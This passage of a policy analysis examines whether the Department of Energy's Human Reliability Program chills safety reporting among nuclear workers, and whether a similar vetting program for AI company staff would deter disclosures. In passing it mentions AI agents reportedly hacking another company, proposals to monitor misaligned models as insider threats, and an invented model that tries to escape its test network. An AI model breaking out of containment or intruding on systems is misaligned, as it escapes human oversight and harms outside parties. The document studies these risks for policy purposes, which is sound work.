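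Part 708 has no similar entry for contractor employees. The technician would have to argue that the referral was intimidation or coercion, or that it changed the conditions of her job. Both arguments seem reasonable, but she would have to win one of them, while the statute already settles the point for her federal colleagues.

Section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbids officials to use security clearances and "access determinations" to punish certain disclosures. It probably does not cover HRP certification directly, because it defines an access determination in terms of classified information. An employee could reply that *Sanchez* treated an HRP revocation as a clearance decision, and that it would be unfair to let the government avoid a lawsuit on that basis and then deny employees the statute's protection. That is a good argument, but *Sanchez* applied the Egan rule and did not interpret this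 statute.

The statute could still help if officials suspended her Q access authorization in reprisal, because a member who loses her clearance also loses her certification. She would have to pursue her complaint within the executive branch, since the statute doesn't give her a right to sue.

### The plan to let the rules expire

The courts are mostly closed to HRP members, so Part 708 is the main protection for contractor employees. On May 29, the Department of Energy (2026) published a direct final rule that would have made Part 708 expire on July 13, 2027, and Part 712 on July 13, 2031. The Department expected no controversy, so it chose a direct final rule, which takes effect without a second round of review if nobody raises a substantive objection.

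The Department withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving objections, four days before it would have taken effect, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The rule therefore never set an expiry date for either part. One commenter had argued that the regulations could lapse automatically even if the Department never held the public comment periods it had promised.

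The Department of Energy could still adopt the plan, however. In May, on the same day as the direct rule, it published an ordinary proposal with identical text to use if it had to withdraw that rule. The proposal was still pending in July, when Foley & Lardner reported that the Department had announced no timetable for a final version. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also paired a direct rule with a matching proposal for its own expiry rule in 2025, and nearly all of that rule took effect.

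The Department of Energy exempted its main nuclear safety rules from the plan, partly because contractors' protection against liability for nuclear accidents depends on them and companies might refuse to sign contracts if the rules could lapse. It did not exempt the rule that protects employees who report violations.

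## Whether evaluation makes people keep quiet

An employee who expects little help from Part 708 or the courts may never mention the broken alarm. Critics of the HRP believe many employees make this choice. If they are right, the program has a chilling effect, meaning that people who would have spoken keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

Members of the program might keep quiet about their own health or about their employer's conduct. The technician could hide her drinking or depression from the site's doctors, or she could choose not to report a manager who is breaking safety rules. Studies of pilots and soldiers give fairly good evidence that people hide illness when an examiner can take them off their duties. The evidence that evaluation stops people from reporting wrongdoing is much weaker and comes mostly from surveys about safety in general.

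### Hiding illness from the examiner

Like HRP members, airline pilots can lose the certificate they need for their job because of a psychological condition. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots, of whom 346 (28.3 percent) did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their medical certificate. 659 (54 percent) would be willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer.

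The pilots gave fear as their reason, so their motive doesn't have to be inferred. But they chose whether to take part, and pilots with something to hide may have been especially likely to answer an anonymous survey. The guarantee was also hypothetical, and pilots might not trust a real one.

American pilots seem to behave similarly. The review *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* describes a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which military aviators often admitted avoiding health care for fear of losing their flying status. The same researchers found that a broader group of US pilots may delay care because they worry about their certificates.

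Some pilots may say nothing because they don't realize they are ill. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. Major depression is about as common among pilots as in the general population, but few pilots disclose it, and fear is probably only part of the reason.

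Military medical records allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare what people disclosed with what doctors had diagnosed. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* made this comparison for US service members who deployed to Afghanistan in 2007. Before leaving, they filled in a health form that asked whether they had sought mental health care in the past year. About 4.2 percent had a recent diagnosis, and only 48.2 percent of them answered yes. Counting their answers to other relevant questions hardly improved the result.

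This study doesn't depend on what people say they would do, but it can't show why they left the information out. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have wanted to deploy with their unit. A psychologist in the HRP who relied on the interview alone could miss a lot. The other parts of the yearly evaluation reduce that risk.

Service members have some reason to worry that seeking mental health treatment will hurt their careers. *Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* compares Air Force personnel who sought treatment in 2010 with similar colleagues who did not. The Air Force discharged 24 percent of those who sought treatment and 15 percent of the others. However, the two groups were equally likely to have their security clearances changed, so fear of losing a clearance may be exaggerated. People who seek treatment may also be sicker to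 begin with, so the discharge figures don't prove that asking for help ended anyone's career. The study covers the Air Force generally, not the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's counterpart to the HRP.

Some people seem more willing to seek treatment when it is confidential. *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military* reports that about 44 percent of military personnel think leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care. In 2009 the Army began testing a confidential alcohol treatment program, and soldiers used it. The Army never expanded it widely, for unknown reasons.

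HRP members who refer themselves for a medical assessment get less confidentiality, because their employer may learn of a recommendation to remove them. The Department could promise to protect their pay during treatment, which might persuade some people who now say nothing to come forward, but it could hardly promise someone who assembles nuclear explosives that a drinking problem would not affect her duties.

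### Why hidden illness doesn't prove hidden wrongdoing

The pilots' 28 percent can't be used to estimate how many HRP members hide safety problems, because employees have less reason to hide those than to hide their own health problems. An employee who admits to a drinking problem can expect to lose her HRP duties for a while even if every official behaves properly, whereas one who reports a broken alarm should lose nothing unless someone breaks the rules to punish her. She can also report the alarm anonymously, which she can't do with her own illness. And if she keeps quiet about the alarm, she remains in danger herself.

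Hiding a condition and keeping quiet about concerns may still be connected. If the technician has hidden her depression from the psychologist, she has a reason not to complain about her supervisor, because complaining would draw attention to her. If, for example, 20 percent of members were hiding a condition and half of them stayed out of disputes for that reason, the medical evaluation would be keeping one member in ten from raising concerns, even if no supervisor had ever abused it. Researchers could test this by asking members anonymously whether they have hidden a condition and whether they have held back concerns.

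### What employees at Pantex said

The most relevant survey comes from Pantex, where many jobs require HRP certification. Two employees there told staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that advises the Department of Energy, that they had suffered retaliation for raising a safety concern. The Department's safety office then studied the whole plant with outside experts and published the results in *Independent Oversight Assessment of Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012). The team spoke to 296 people in interviews and focus groups, and 437 of the 701 employees it randomly selected for an electronic survey completed it.

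The same experts surveyed the Washington headquarters of the Office of Environmental Management, which oversees the cleanup of old nuclear sites and probably has few HRP members. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Pantex | Cleanup headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Management does not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns | 65% | 45% |
| I can openly challenge management's decisions | 30% | 43% |
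| Constructive criticism is encouraged | 30% | 50% |
| I can approach management with concerns | 45% | 58% |
| Management wants concerns reported | 45% | 50% |
| Concerns that people raise are addressed | 40% | 45% |

Both critics and defenders of the HRP can find support in the table. Pantex did worse on the last five rows but much better on the first, the only one about retaliation. The HRP may not explain any of these gaps, because office workers and weapons technicians differ in many other ways.

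Workplaces outside the weapons program have had similar results. At Hanford, a cleanup site in Washington State, 30 percent of the Department's own employees felt they could question their bosses, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, a Utah broadcaster. That is the same share as at Pantex. In a 2015 survey of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Employees are evidently afraid to speak up in many places without an HRP, so the fear at Pantex could exist without the program, though the program may add to it.

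Differences within Pantex offer slightly better evidence. The security, engineering and special nuclear materials divisions scored significantly lower than the rest of the plant on three of the questions, including whether people could openly challenge management. The security and nuclear materials divisions probably have many HRP members. But the guards had other grievances, such as worn-out radios and towers without air conditioning, and only 31.3 percent of the security staff in the sample answered. The Department of Energy also compared divisions and job categories on these questions, but did not compare certified employees with uncertified ones.

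Union membership may have helped people speak up. Workers in the Metal Trades Council, one of the plant's two unions, felt freer to challenge management than other non-managers. Some of them probably held HRP certification. If so, a certified union member may be less afraid to challenge management than an uncertified employee without a union.

The interviews contain the most direct hint of a link to the HRP. The team found a strong perception that managers punished people for "rocking the boat", and its examples of punishment included the risk of losing qualifications. Glenn Podonsky, who headed the safety office, repeated this to the Board in *Statement of Mr. Glenn Podonsky* (2013). "Qualifications" could well include HRP certification, but the word could also mean approval to carry out a particular procedure. Some other interviewees said they saw no fear of raising concerns.

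The program created a practical obstacle for employees at Pantex who wanted to raise concerns. The coordinator of the employee concerns program, who takes complaints outside the chain of command, had no HRP certification and so could not enter a part of the plant called the South End. Employees who worked there had to go elsewhere to meet the coordinator. The plant also had only one coordinator for 3,500 employees, down from three. The Department could solve the access problem by certifying the coordinator, but the coordinator would then depend on officials whom employees might want to complain about.

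Many Pantex employees also gave reasons other than fear for keeping quiet. They didn't want more paperwork, or they had stopped reporting problems because nobody replied. One repair to a door stop had taken two years. Counting every unreported problem as evidence of a chilling effect would therefore exaggerate the effect.

### Surveys that employees did not trust

People who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer a survey about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined this problem across the Department in *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016). It compared independent reviews, including the one at Pantex, with surveys that contractors and the Department's site offices had run themselves. It judged the independent reviews sound, but found that many of the self-run surveys used poor methods and made the sites look more open than they were.

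Response rates for the surveys in the independent reviews ranged from 62 to 92 percent, while those for the self-assessments were as low as about 5 percent. Contractor officials told GAO that some of the low rates reflected worries about anonymity.

Events at two sites support those officials. At the Savannah River Site, responses dropped within hours of a survey's launch, after an employee questioned whether the electronic folder that stored the answers would keep them anonymous. Only 18 of 97 employees took part. At Hanford, the Department abandoned its first attempt at a survey in 2012 because the answers turned out to be traceable to names. A contractor employee told GAO that, when the survey resumed, participants said some managers were pressing employees for favorable answers. The consultant running the survey later destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who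 wrote them. Elsewhere, some employees doubted a survey's anonymity because the sign-on screen warned that their computer activity might be monitored.

That warning is the closest these surveys come to showing that monitoring itself makes employees wary. It was a standard notice, and it could make them wary even if nobody was watching. But it concerned computers, and an employee who distrusts a computer may still be willing to talk to a psychologist.

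A low response rate is weak evidence of fear on its own. Exchange Monitor (2014) reported on a study of the NNSA that treated poor participation, along with many calls to its hotline, as signs that staff feared reprisal. But people also ignore surveys because they are busy or expect nothing to change. The hotline calls are even harder to interpret, since the callers were worried but not too frightened to call.

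Missing answers also limit what anyone can conclude from the answers given. At Pantex, 65 percent of the 437 respondents, or about 284 people, agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. The true figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 41 percent, if all 264 people who didn't respond would have disagreed, to 78 percent, if all of them would have agreed. At a response rate of 5 percent, the range would be 95 points wide, so the survey would provide almost no information about the workforce.

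Officials could also read similar survey answers in opposite ways. At Hanford's waste treatment plant, 63 to 74 percent of respondents told the contractor that they could raise concerns without fear of the consequences, and the contractor considered this good news. In an independent survey, 72 to 80 percent agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, but the Department's reviewers marked the subject as needing attention.

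GAO found several other things that could discourage employees from reporting. Some contractors placed their employee concerns programs in the human resources or legal office, which also defended the company against retaliation claims. One concerns manager said the company's lawyer had pressed her to change her finding that a safety complaint was justified. The Department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. These could deter employees whether or not they were in the HRP.

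### What later reviews found

GAO made six recommendations in 2016, and now lists four as implemented and one as closed without being implemented. Since January 2017, for example, the Department has had clear authority to fine a contractor for retaliating against an employee over nuclear safety. The most important recommendation here, which is still open, is that an independent third party regularly measure how willing contractor employees are to raise concerns, with safeguards for anonymity. GAO says the Department has made substantial progress on it, including 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal 2025. A report on the lessons from the Department's survey reviews was due in 2026.

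Much of this later work has examined the quality of the surveys, not the level of fear. The Department of Energy (2020) assessed how eight field offices and their contractors monitored safety culture. Its *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2024) examined the surveys that CNS had run at Y-12 since 2020. According to GAO, the earlier assessments found that sites still needed to significantly improve how they designed surveys and analyzed the answers. Better surveys will help, but they don't show whether employees have become more willing to speak.

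The Idaho National Laboratory received the most favorable review. Its contractor, Battelle, has surveyed employees regularly since 2011 about leadership, engagement and safety, which the Department of Energy (2024) rated a best practice. A jury also found that Battelle had retaliated against Roman Gonzales, a guard. Both findings can be correct, because a survey that measures the mood of a large workforce well can still miss how one employee is treated.

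EFCOG (2024), a group that represents the Department's contractors, listed a "non-conducive environment to report" problems among the defects in the contractors' organizational culture. Separate EFCOG slides describe a Department review that found that staff were too little involved in identifying safety issues. The slides do not attribute this weakness to fear.

### How to measure the effect of the HRP

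The number of safety concerns employees report depends on both how many hazards they see and how willing they are to report them. The simplest test, comparing how often certified and uncertified employees at one site report concerns, could therefore easily mislead. Suppose 100 certified employees see 20 hazards a year and report half, while 100 uncertified employees see 10 and report them all. Each group files 10 reports, even though the certified employees are half as likely to report a hazard they see.

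Researchers could avoid this problem by starting from hazards they know existed. Maintenance crews and inspectors regularly find broken alarms, missing labels and taped-down switches. For each one, researchers could ask who must have seen it earlier and whether any of those people reported it. If certified employees had reported 40 percent of such hazards and uncertified employees in similar work had reported 60 percent, that would be evidence that certified employees were more likely to keep quiet, though it wouldn't show why.

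Certified employees also report one another, so a researcher would have to count complaints about managers and working conditions separately. Separating named reports from anonymous ones would also help, because employees who are afraid would probably turn to anonymous channels, whereas those who don't care would probably file fewer reports of both kinds.

A before-and-after comparison would control for some of the differences between jobs. The Idaho National Laboratory is a promising place for one, because its guards joined the HRP in 2015, four years after Battelle's survey began. Suppose the share of guards who felt free to raise concerns fell from 70 to 60 percent after 2015, while the share among other employees rose from 70 to 73 percent. The estimated effect of the program would be a 13-point drop.

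| Share who feel free to raise concerns (all figures assumed) | Before 2015 | After 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, who joined the HRP | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Other employees | 70% | 73% | +3 points |
| Estimated effect of the HRP | | | −13 points |

The estimate would be right only if, without the HRP, the guards' answers would have changed in the same way as everyone else's. A new security manager or a dispute over shifts could have affected the guards alone. Guards who disliked the idea of a yearly psychological interview may have left, in which case the later answers came from a different group. The guards also already needed a fitness-for-duty certificate, so the comparison would measure only the effect of adding the HRP to an existing evaluation. The effect could be larger on employees who had never been evaluated.

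An experiment could isolate the effect of fearing a hostile supervisor. Researchers could describe the broken alarm to certified employees and ask whether they would report it. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the supervisor who wants the matter dropped also writes the yearly HRP review, and the other half would read that someone else writes it. A difference in the answers would then come from the supervisor's role in the review. Researchers would still need to check the answers against actual reports, because the experiment would measure only what people say they would do.

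This would work only if employees trusted the researchers. *The prevalence of medical symptoms in military aircrew* describes a cheap way to collect anonymous answers, which the Israeli air force used at its yearly medical examinations. Aviators filled in a paper questionnaire with no identifying marks on their own and put it in a sealed container. An outside team could do the same at the yearly HRP training and give the form to uncertified employees at their own courses.

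The study would also have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 360 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 60 percent at the usual statistical threshold. At Pantex's response rate, they would need to invite roughly 1,150 people in all. A program with more than 9,000 members could easily supply half of them, and a single large site probably could too.

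## Whether a similar program for AI staff would deter disclosures

AI companies now have some of the same worries that led the Department of Energy to set up the HRP. A few of their employees could copy or damage something that foreign governments badly want, and the companies would like to identify in advance any who might do so. They also rely on those employees to notice and report unsafe models. If yearly evaluation makes a nuclear technician less willing to report a broken alarm, it could make an AI engineer less willing to object to a release. No AI company seems to have adopted such a program, so the best available evidence comes from proposals and from how AI staff have behaved without one.

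### What governments and companies have proposed

Most of the proposals aim to protect model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. The paper also describes a more drastic proposal from 2024, in which a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The original Manhattan Project built the first nuclear weapons, and a government-run successor might well adopt the personnel rules of today's weapons sites.

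So far the government has preferred voluntary help. The White House's June directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would help to vet or what would count against them, and it does not protect employees who object to a company's decision. IFP, a Washington think tank, has similarly proposed that the government help advanced AI data centers with personnel screening and monitoring.

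Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the fullest account of how vetting could work. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of official lists. Employees who query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also need a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the company would weigh factors the government already uses for clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. The Security Level 5 Task Force, which has written a security standard for AI, also proposes graduated vetting and monitoring.

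Unlike the HRP, this plan has no yearly psychological interview and no yearly report from the supervisor, which is the part of the HRP that critics fear most. The US government's continuous vetting of clearance holders relies largely on automated checks of criminal, financial and similar records, and a supervisor who resents an employee's objections can't add a false debt to those records. The plan doesn't name the HRP as a model, and apparently neither does any other prominent proposal for AI staff.

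Some writers on AI security favor a system that is gentler than the HRP but looks for some of the same things. Colleagues would watch for stress, money trouble and dissatisfaction in one another, and a report would normally lead to help for the person reported. Clear confidentiality rules would cover anyone who reported a senior manager. The combination is sensible, but treating dissatisfaction as a warning sign could discourage employees from objecting to unsafe plans, which the company needs them to do.

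The proposals that most resemble the HRP's continuous evaluation are for AI systems, not people. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that the government continuously evaluate and monitor the models it uses for high-stakes work, because a model that pursues the wrong goals can do the same damage as a human insider. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) also applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems.

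The companies' own measures deal mostly with espionage. OpenAI has trained employees to recognize spies who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or befriend a parent at a playground. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that Anthropic and Google have given staff similar warnings. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have begun advertising for counterintelligence specialists, with most salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000.

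Some company measures could discourage disclosures even without an HRP. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an investigator who would combine data from various sources to find insider threats and run discreet inquiries with the legal and human resources departments, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. Such an investigator could also trace an employee who had told a journalist about a safety problem. Just Security recommends that companies log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce. Those logs would help catch a thief but would also show who had run the tests behind an anonymous complaint.

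### How far Part 712 could reach

The Department of Energy could bring some AI jobs into the HRP without changing the regulation. Section 712.10(a)(4) covers positions with the potential to "significantly impact national security", even if the employee doesn't work near plutonium. The clause also covers positions with the potential to cause unacceptable damage, but this would rarely apply to AI jobs because the Department defines such damage almost entirely in nuclear terms. Suitable positions could come from the June memorandum, which requires the Department to help plan high-security computing facilities and, through its Genesis Mission, develop ways to apply AI to national security. An engineer at a weapons laboratory who could secretly alter a model used for that work might qualify.

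The rule that a site must first try tighter controls might keep many AI positions out of the program. A site could require two people to approve any copy of the weights, for example, or limit employees to the parts of the code they need.

People who already hold a newly designated job must immediately sign the releases and waivers and take the introductory course, or lose the position. They then complete the rest of the evaluation on an expedited schedule. An AI researcher at a laboratory could therefore have to join a program that nobody mentioned when she was hired.

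Part 712 also applies to the Department's contractors and subcontractors. Its definition of a contractor is broad enough to include a commercial company that performs work under a federal contract, license or other arrangement. An AI company that supplied the Department with a model could probably meet that definition, at least for the employees who did that work.

The government would need another way to reach a company without such an agreement, such as a contract with another agency. In Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm expects agencies to turn the memorandum's main principles into contract requirements. Staff evaluation isn't one of those principles, but an agency could also require it by contract.

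Congress could also pass a law. RAND has outlined four approaches to AI security, and the choice among them would determine whether a company could refuse to comply. The government could enforce standards on every developer of high-risk models, or it could authorize developers only for federal use, so a company could avoid the rules by giving up federal customers. Alternatively, an industry group could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with government help. Any of these approaches could include personnel rules.

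A company could also write its own policy, but federal disability law would limit it. An employer may require a medical examination of a current employee only if the examination is job-related and necessary to the business. A psychological interview for staff who handle model weights might meet that standard, but the company would have no federal regulation to cite in defending it.

Copying the HRP unchanged would exclude many of the best researchers. Certification requires a Q access authorization, and the government generally grants clearances only to citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens. The Department of Energy can also exempt people from its certification requirements, but only case by case and with an Under Secretary's approval.

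An AI version would therefore probably have to drop the clearance requirement. That could help an employee who wanted to sue, since Kavanaugh relied partly on that requirement when he extended the Egan rule to the HRP. A new regulation might also be short-lived. If the Department of Energy issued it under the Atomic Energy Act, a presidential order would call for it to expire within five years, as the Department explained in May.

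### What the program might prevent

In January, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, Mint's *AI national security threat* reports. A Chinese start-up had offered Ding a post as chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that stolen AI is easier to exploit than stolen chip designs. A rival can reuse code quickly but would still have to build the hardware from a chip design.

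In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes further allegations in a court filing that he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing secrets or working for a foreign government.

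These cases support checking foreign contacts and limiting access more than psychological evaluation. The counterintelligence evaluation that some HRP positions require might have uncovered Ding's job offer or Alfozan's contact with the royal. The press reports don't describe either man as unstable or hostile at work. Alfozan's lawyer told Mint that the allegations were "wholly out of character". If the charges prove true and the lawyer is right about his character, Alfozan is the sort of person who would pass a behavioral review.

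Tightening access might also have been cheaper. NDTV reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects.

The risk of sabotage is a stronger argument for behavioral evaluation. An angry engineer could corrupt the data that a model learns from, and colleagues might notice the anger long before anyone found the damage. Most of the computer saboteurs that Bunn and Sagan describe had already worried the people around them. But an engineer whose safety warnings keep getting ignored will probably be angry too, and she may have the same access. An evaluator would have to tell the two engineers apart, and the supervisor who ignored the warnings would supply much of the evidence.

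The program's effect on coercion is harder to assess because it depends on how the company treats people who come forward. Former intelligence officers told The Straits Times that spies may try to blackmail or coerce employees, including executives. If an employee with gambling debts could admit them early and keep her job, a blackmailer could no longer threaten to expose them, but if she would be fired for admitting them, his threat would become stronger. The program would also have to cover executives, who might be reluctant to submit to evaluation by their own employees.

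### Why silence could cost more at an AI company

Only a few people may see the results of a dangerous test before a company releases a model. Suppose each of them has a 20 percent chance of reporting a bad result to someone who can act on it, and that fear of the program cuts this to 10 percent.

| People who see the result (all figures assumed) | Chance that someone reports it, without the fear | Chance with the fear |
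|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |

If each witness becomes half as likely to speak up, somebody in a group of 20 will probably still do so, but in a group of three the chance that anyone does falls from about one in two to about one in four. These figures assume that each person decides independently. The chance could fall further if the company punished one of the three, because the other two would hear about it.

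Outside testers may catch some of the same problems, but they usually see less than the staff do. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company. When a model itself is the threat, a company needs its engineers to report strange behavior quickly, even if it turns out to be harmless.

AI staff also have fewer rules to cite. The technician can show that her alarm is broken, and her site's regulations require a working one. An AI engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is often making a prediction, which other experts may dispute. Part 712 ties reliability to following rules, so under a similar program, if the engineer refuses an instruction that breaks no rule, her refusal may count against her regardless of the danger she sees.

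The companies' written policies could partly fill this gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. An engineer who can show that a release would breach her company's policy has a claim that others can check. But a company can't foresee every danger when it writes its policy, and it can change the policy later.

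Some warnings will also be mistaken, and a company that delayed every release until nobody objected might never release anything. Managers need the authority to overrule an engineer, but they can overrule her without deciding whether she is fit to work there.

### An invented engineer in the program

In an invented example, an AI company supplies a model to the Department of Energy and has agreed to put the employees who handle its weights through the HRP. One of them is an engineer who tests models before release. In 200 simulated runs, the newest model tried to break out of its test network six times. She wants two months to find out why. Her supervisor, who has promised to release the model in three weeks, thinks a flaw in the simulation explains the six runs. Competent engineers could agree with either.

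She tells a meeting that the release would be reckless. When he asks her to turn off a monitoring tool to speed up the last tests, she refuses. That evening she writes to the board.

A fair supervisor could record the disagreement and assign the task to someone else without involving the HRP. A hostile one could call the refusal a failure to follow a work directive, which is on Part 712's list of concerns. He could also raise a security concern, that an employee who thinks the company is reckless might leak the weights, and then remove her the next morning.

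| Step | What happens to the engineer | How much depends on her supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | She stops her HRP duties and loses access | Everything |
| Temporary removal | The company's HRP management official must direct it after the supervisor's written notice | Everything |
| Medical referral | Managers can send her to a doctor or psychologist, who makes an independent recommendation | The referral may, but the recommendation should not |
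| The company's evaluation | The management official decides whether she still meets the requirements | A lot, because he is a main witness |
| Federal review | The certifying official and the Manager rely on a case chronology | Some, because the chronology may begin with his notice |
| Hearing after a revocation | She can question him under oath, but any doubt counts against her | Least |

The psychologist would probably find her healthy, just as the Y-12 psychologist supported Leslie Smith. But a psychologist can't judge whether six failures in 200 runs are a reason to delay a release, and a federal Manager who normally oversees nuclear work might not be able to either. Both would probably ask the company's technical staff, who may report to the supervisor or share his deadline.

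Removal would also cut the engineer off from her evidence, because she would lose access to the model and possibly to the test results. Anyone can test the technician's alarm after she has left the vault, but the engineer's claim would stay unproven if nobody else wanted to repeat her 200 runs.

The HRP could also work too slowly to help the engineer. Smith's psychologist recommended her return within three days, and on that timeline the engineer would be back at work before the release. Brien Williams waited more than six months at Pantex. If the engineer's case took that long, she would return about five months after the model's release, even if officials cleared her completely.

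The board has no role in Part 712. If the directors agree with her letter, they can delay the release, but the program's officials still have to decide whether she is reliable. A supervisor could lose the argument about the model and still keep her out of the tests.

### What AI staff have done without such a program

Staff at AI companies already raise concerns internally. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some of its staff told senior leaders and the board that its security was too weak, according to five people who spoke to NDTV. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI told NDTV that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. In August, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter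 of the company's production engineers to security work.

These employees, like defenders of the HRP, wanted better protection against theft. But they were criticizing their managers' priorities, so a program that gave those managers power over their access could have discouraged them from complaining. The NDTV report mentions no punishment, which suggests that an AI company can tolerate this kind of criticism for years without acting on it.

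OpenAI's treatment of Leopold Aschenbrenner is closer to the invented case. The company dismissed him from its safety staff in April 2024. He later said it had formally warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and had told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI, which had accused him of leaking information, denied that raising his concerns with the board had led to his departure. No court has settled the dispute. As in Smith's case, the company needed only its ordinary disciplinary powers. Under an HRP, a supervisor could have treated the same memo as a sign that he might leak secrets and immediately removed him from his duties.

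Many of the best-known warnings have come from people who had already left their companies or who stayed anonymous. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and then wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. Will DePue left OpenAI in April 2026 and later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns about risk. Of the five signatories who still worked at the two companies, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously and the one at Google DeepMind gave his name.

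The letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. This supports the view that AI warnings are often contested judgments. That view applies less to the early complaints about OpenAI's security, which described weaknesses an auditor could have checked.

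Employees at some companies now risk little by warning that AI in general is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and their chief executives called for regulation, so an employee who agrees with them is hardly dissenting. She takes a greater risk if she argues that her manager should delay a particular model, because that could cost the company money and embarrass someone who controls her work.

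An HRP would probably reduce internal warnings more than public statements by former employees, over whom it would have no direct power. Some people who would have objected before a release might wait until they had resigned and then speak publicly. The public might hear as many warnings as before, but they would come later and from people who could no longer rerun the tests. This prediction is based on a few visible cases. Nobody knows how many employees have kept quiet, and those who spoke may have been unusually brave or financially secure.

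### Why leaving protects some employees more than others

AI staff often move between companies, Mint reports, whereas a nuclear technician may live near the only plant that needs her skills. The same program might therefore frighten AI staff less, since an employee with other job offers has less reason to fear a bad review. But that depends on each company deciding for itself whom to remove. If the government made one decision that every company followed, a removed engineer would lose access to the whole industry, which is much closer to what happens to a technician whose certification the Department revokes.

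Foreign employees have less freedom to leave in either case. Someone on a common type of work visa usually has up to 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job. The vetting proposals would also examine foreign employees' contacts more closely than other employees' contacts. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat.

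The government has already shown how quickly it can affect AI staff's access to models. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models. Just Security reports that Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality and suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Nobody had accused those employees of anything, but one who lost access for eighteen days might hesitate to give officials a reason to look at her file.

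Employees can also lose a lot of money by leaving. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be preparing to sell shares to the public. An engineer dismissed before then could lose shares worth more than a year's salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. It dropped the clause after journalists exposed it. The HRP's rule that removal is not in itself a reason to lose pay or benefits might protect an engineer's salary, but it wasn't written for stock awards.

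A former engineer who kept her test results to prove a danger could also be accused of taking confidential files. OpenAI and Apple have been fighting in court over similar claims about poached employees.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some of these employees. It covers staff at developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague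 in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem.

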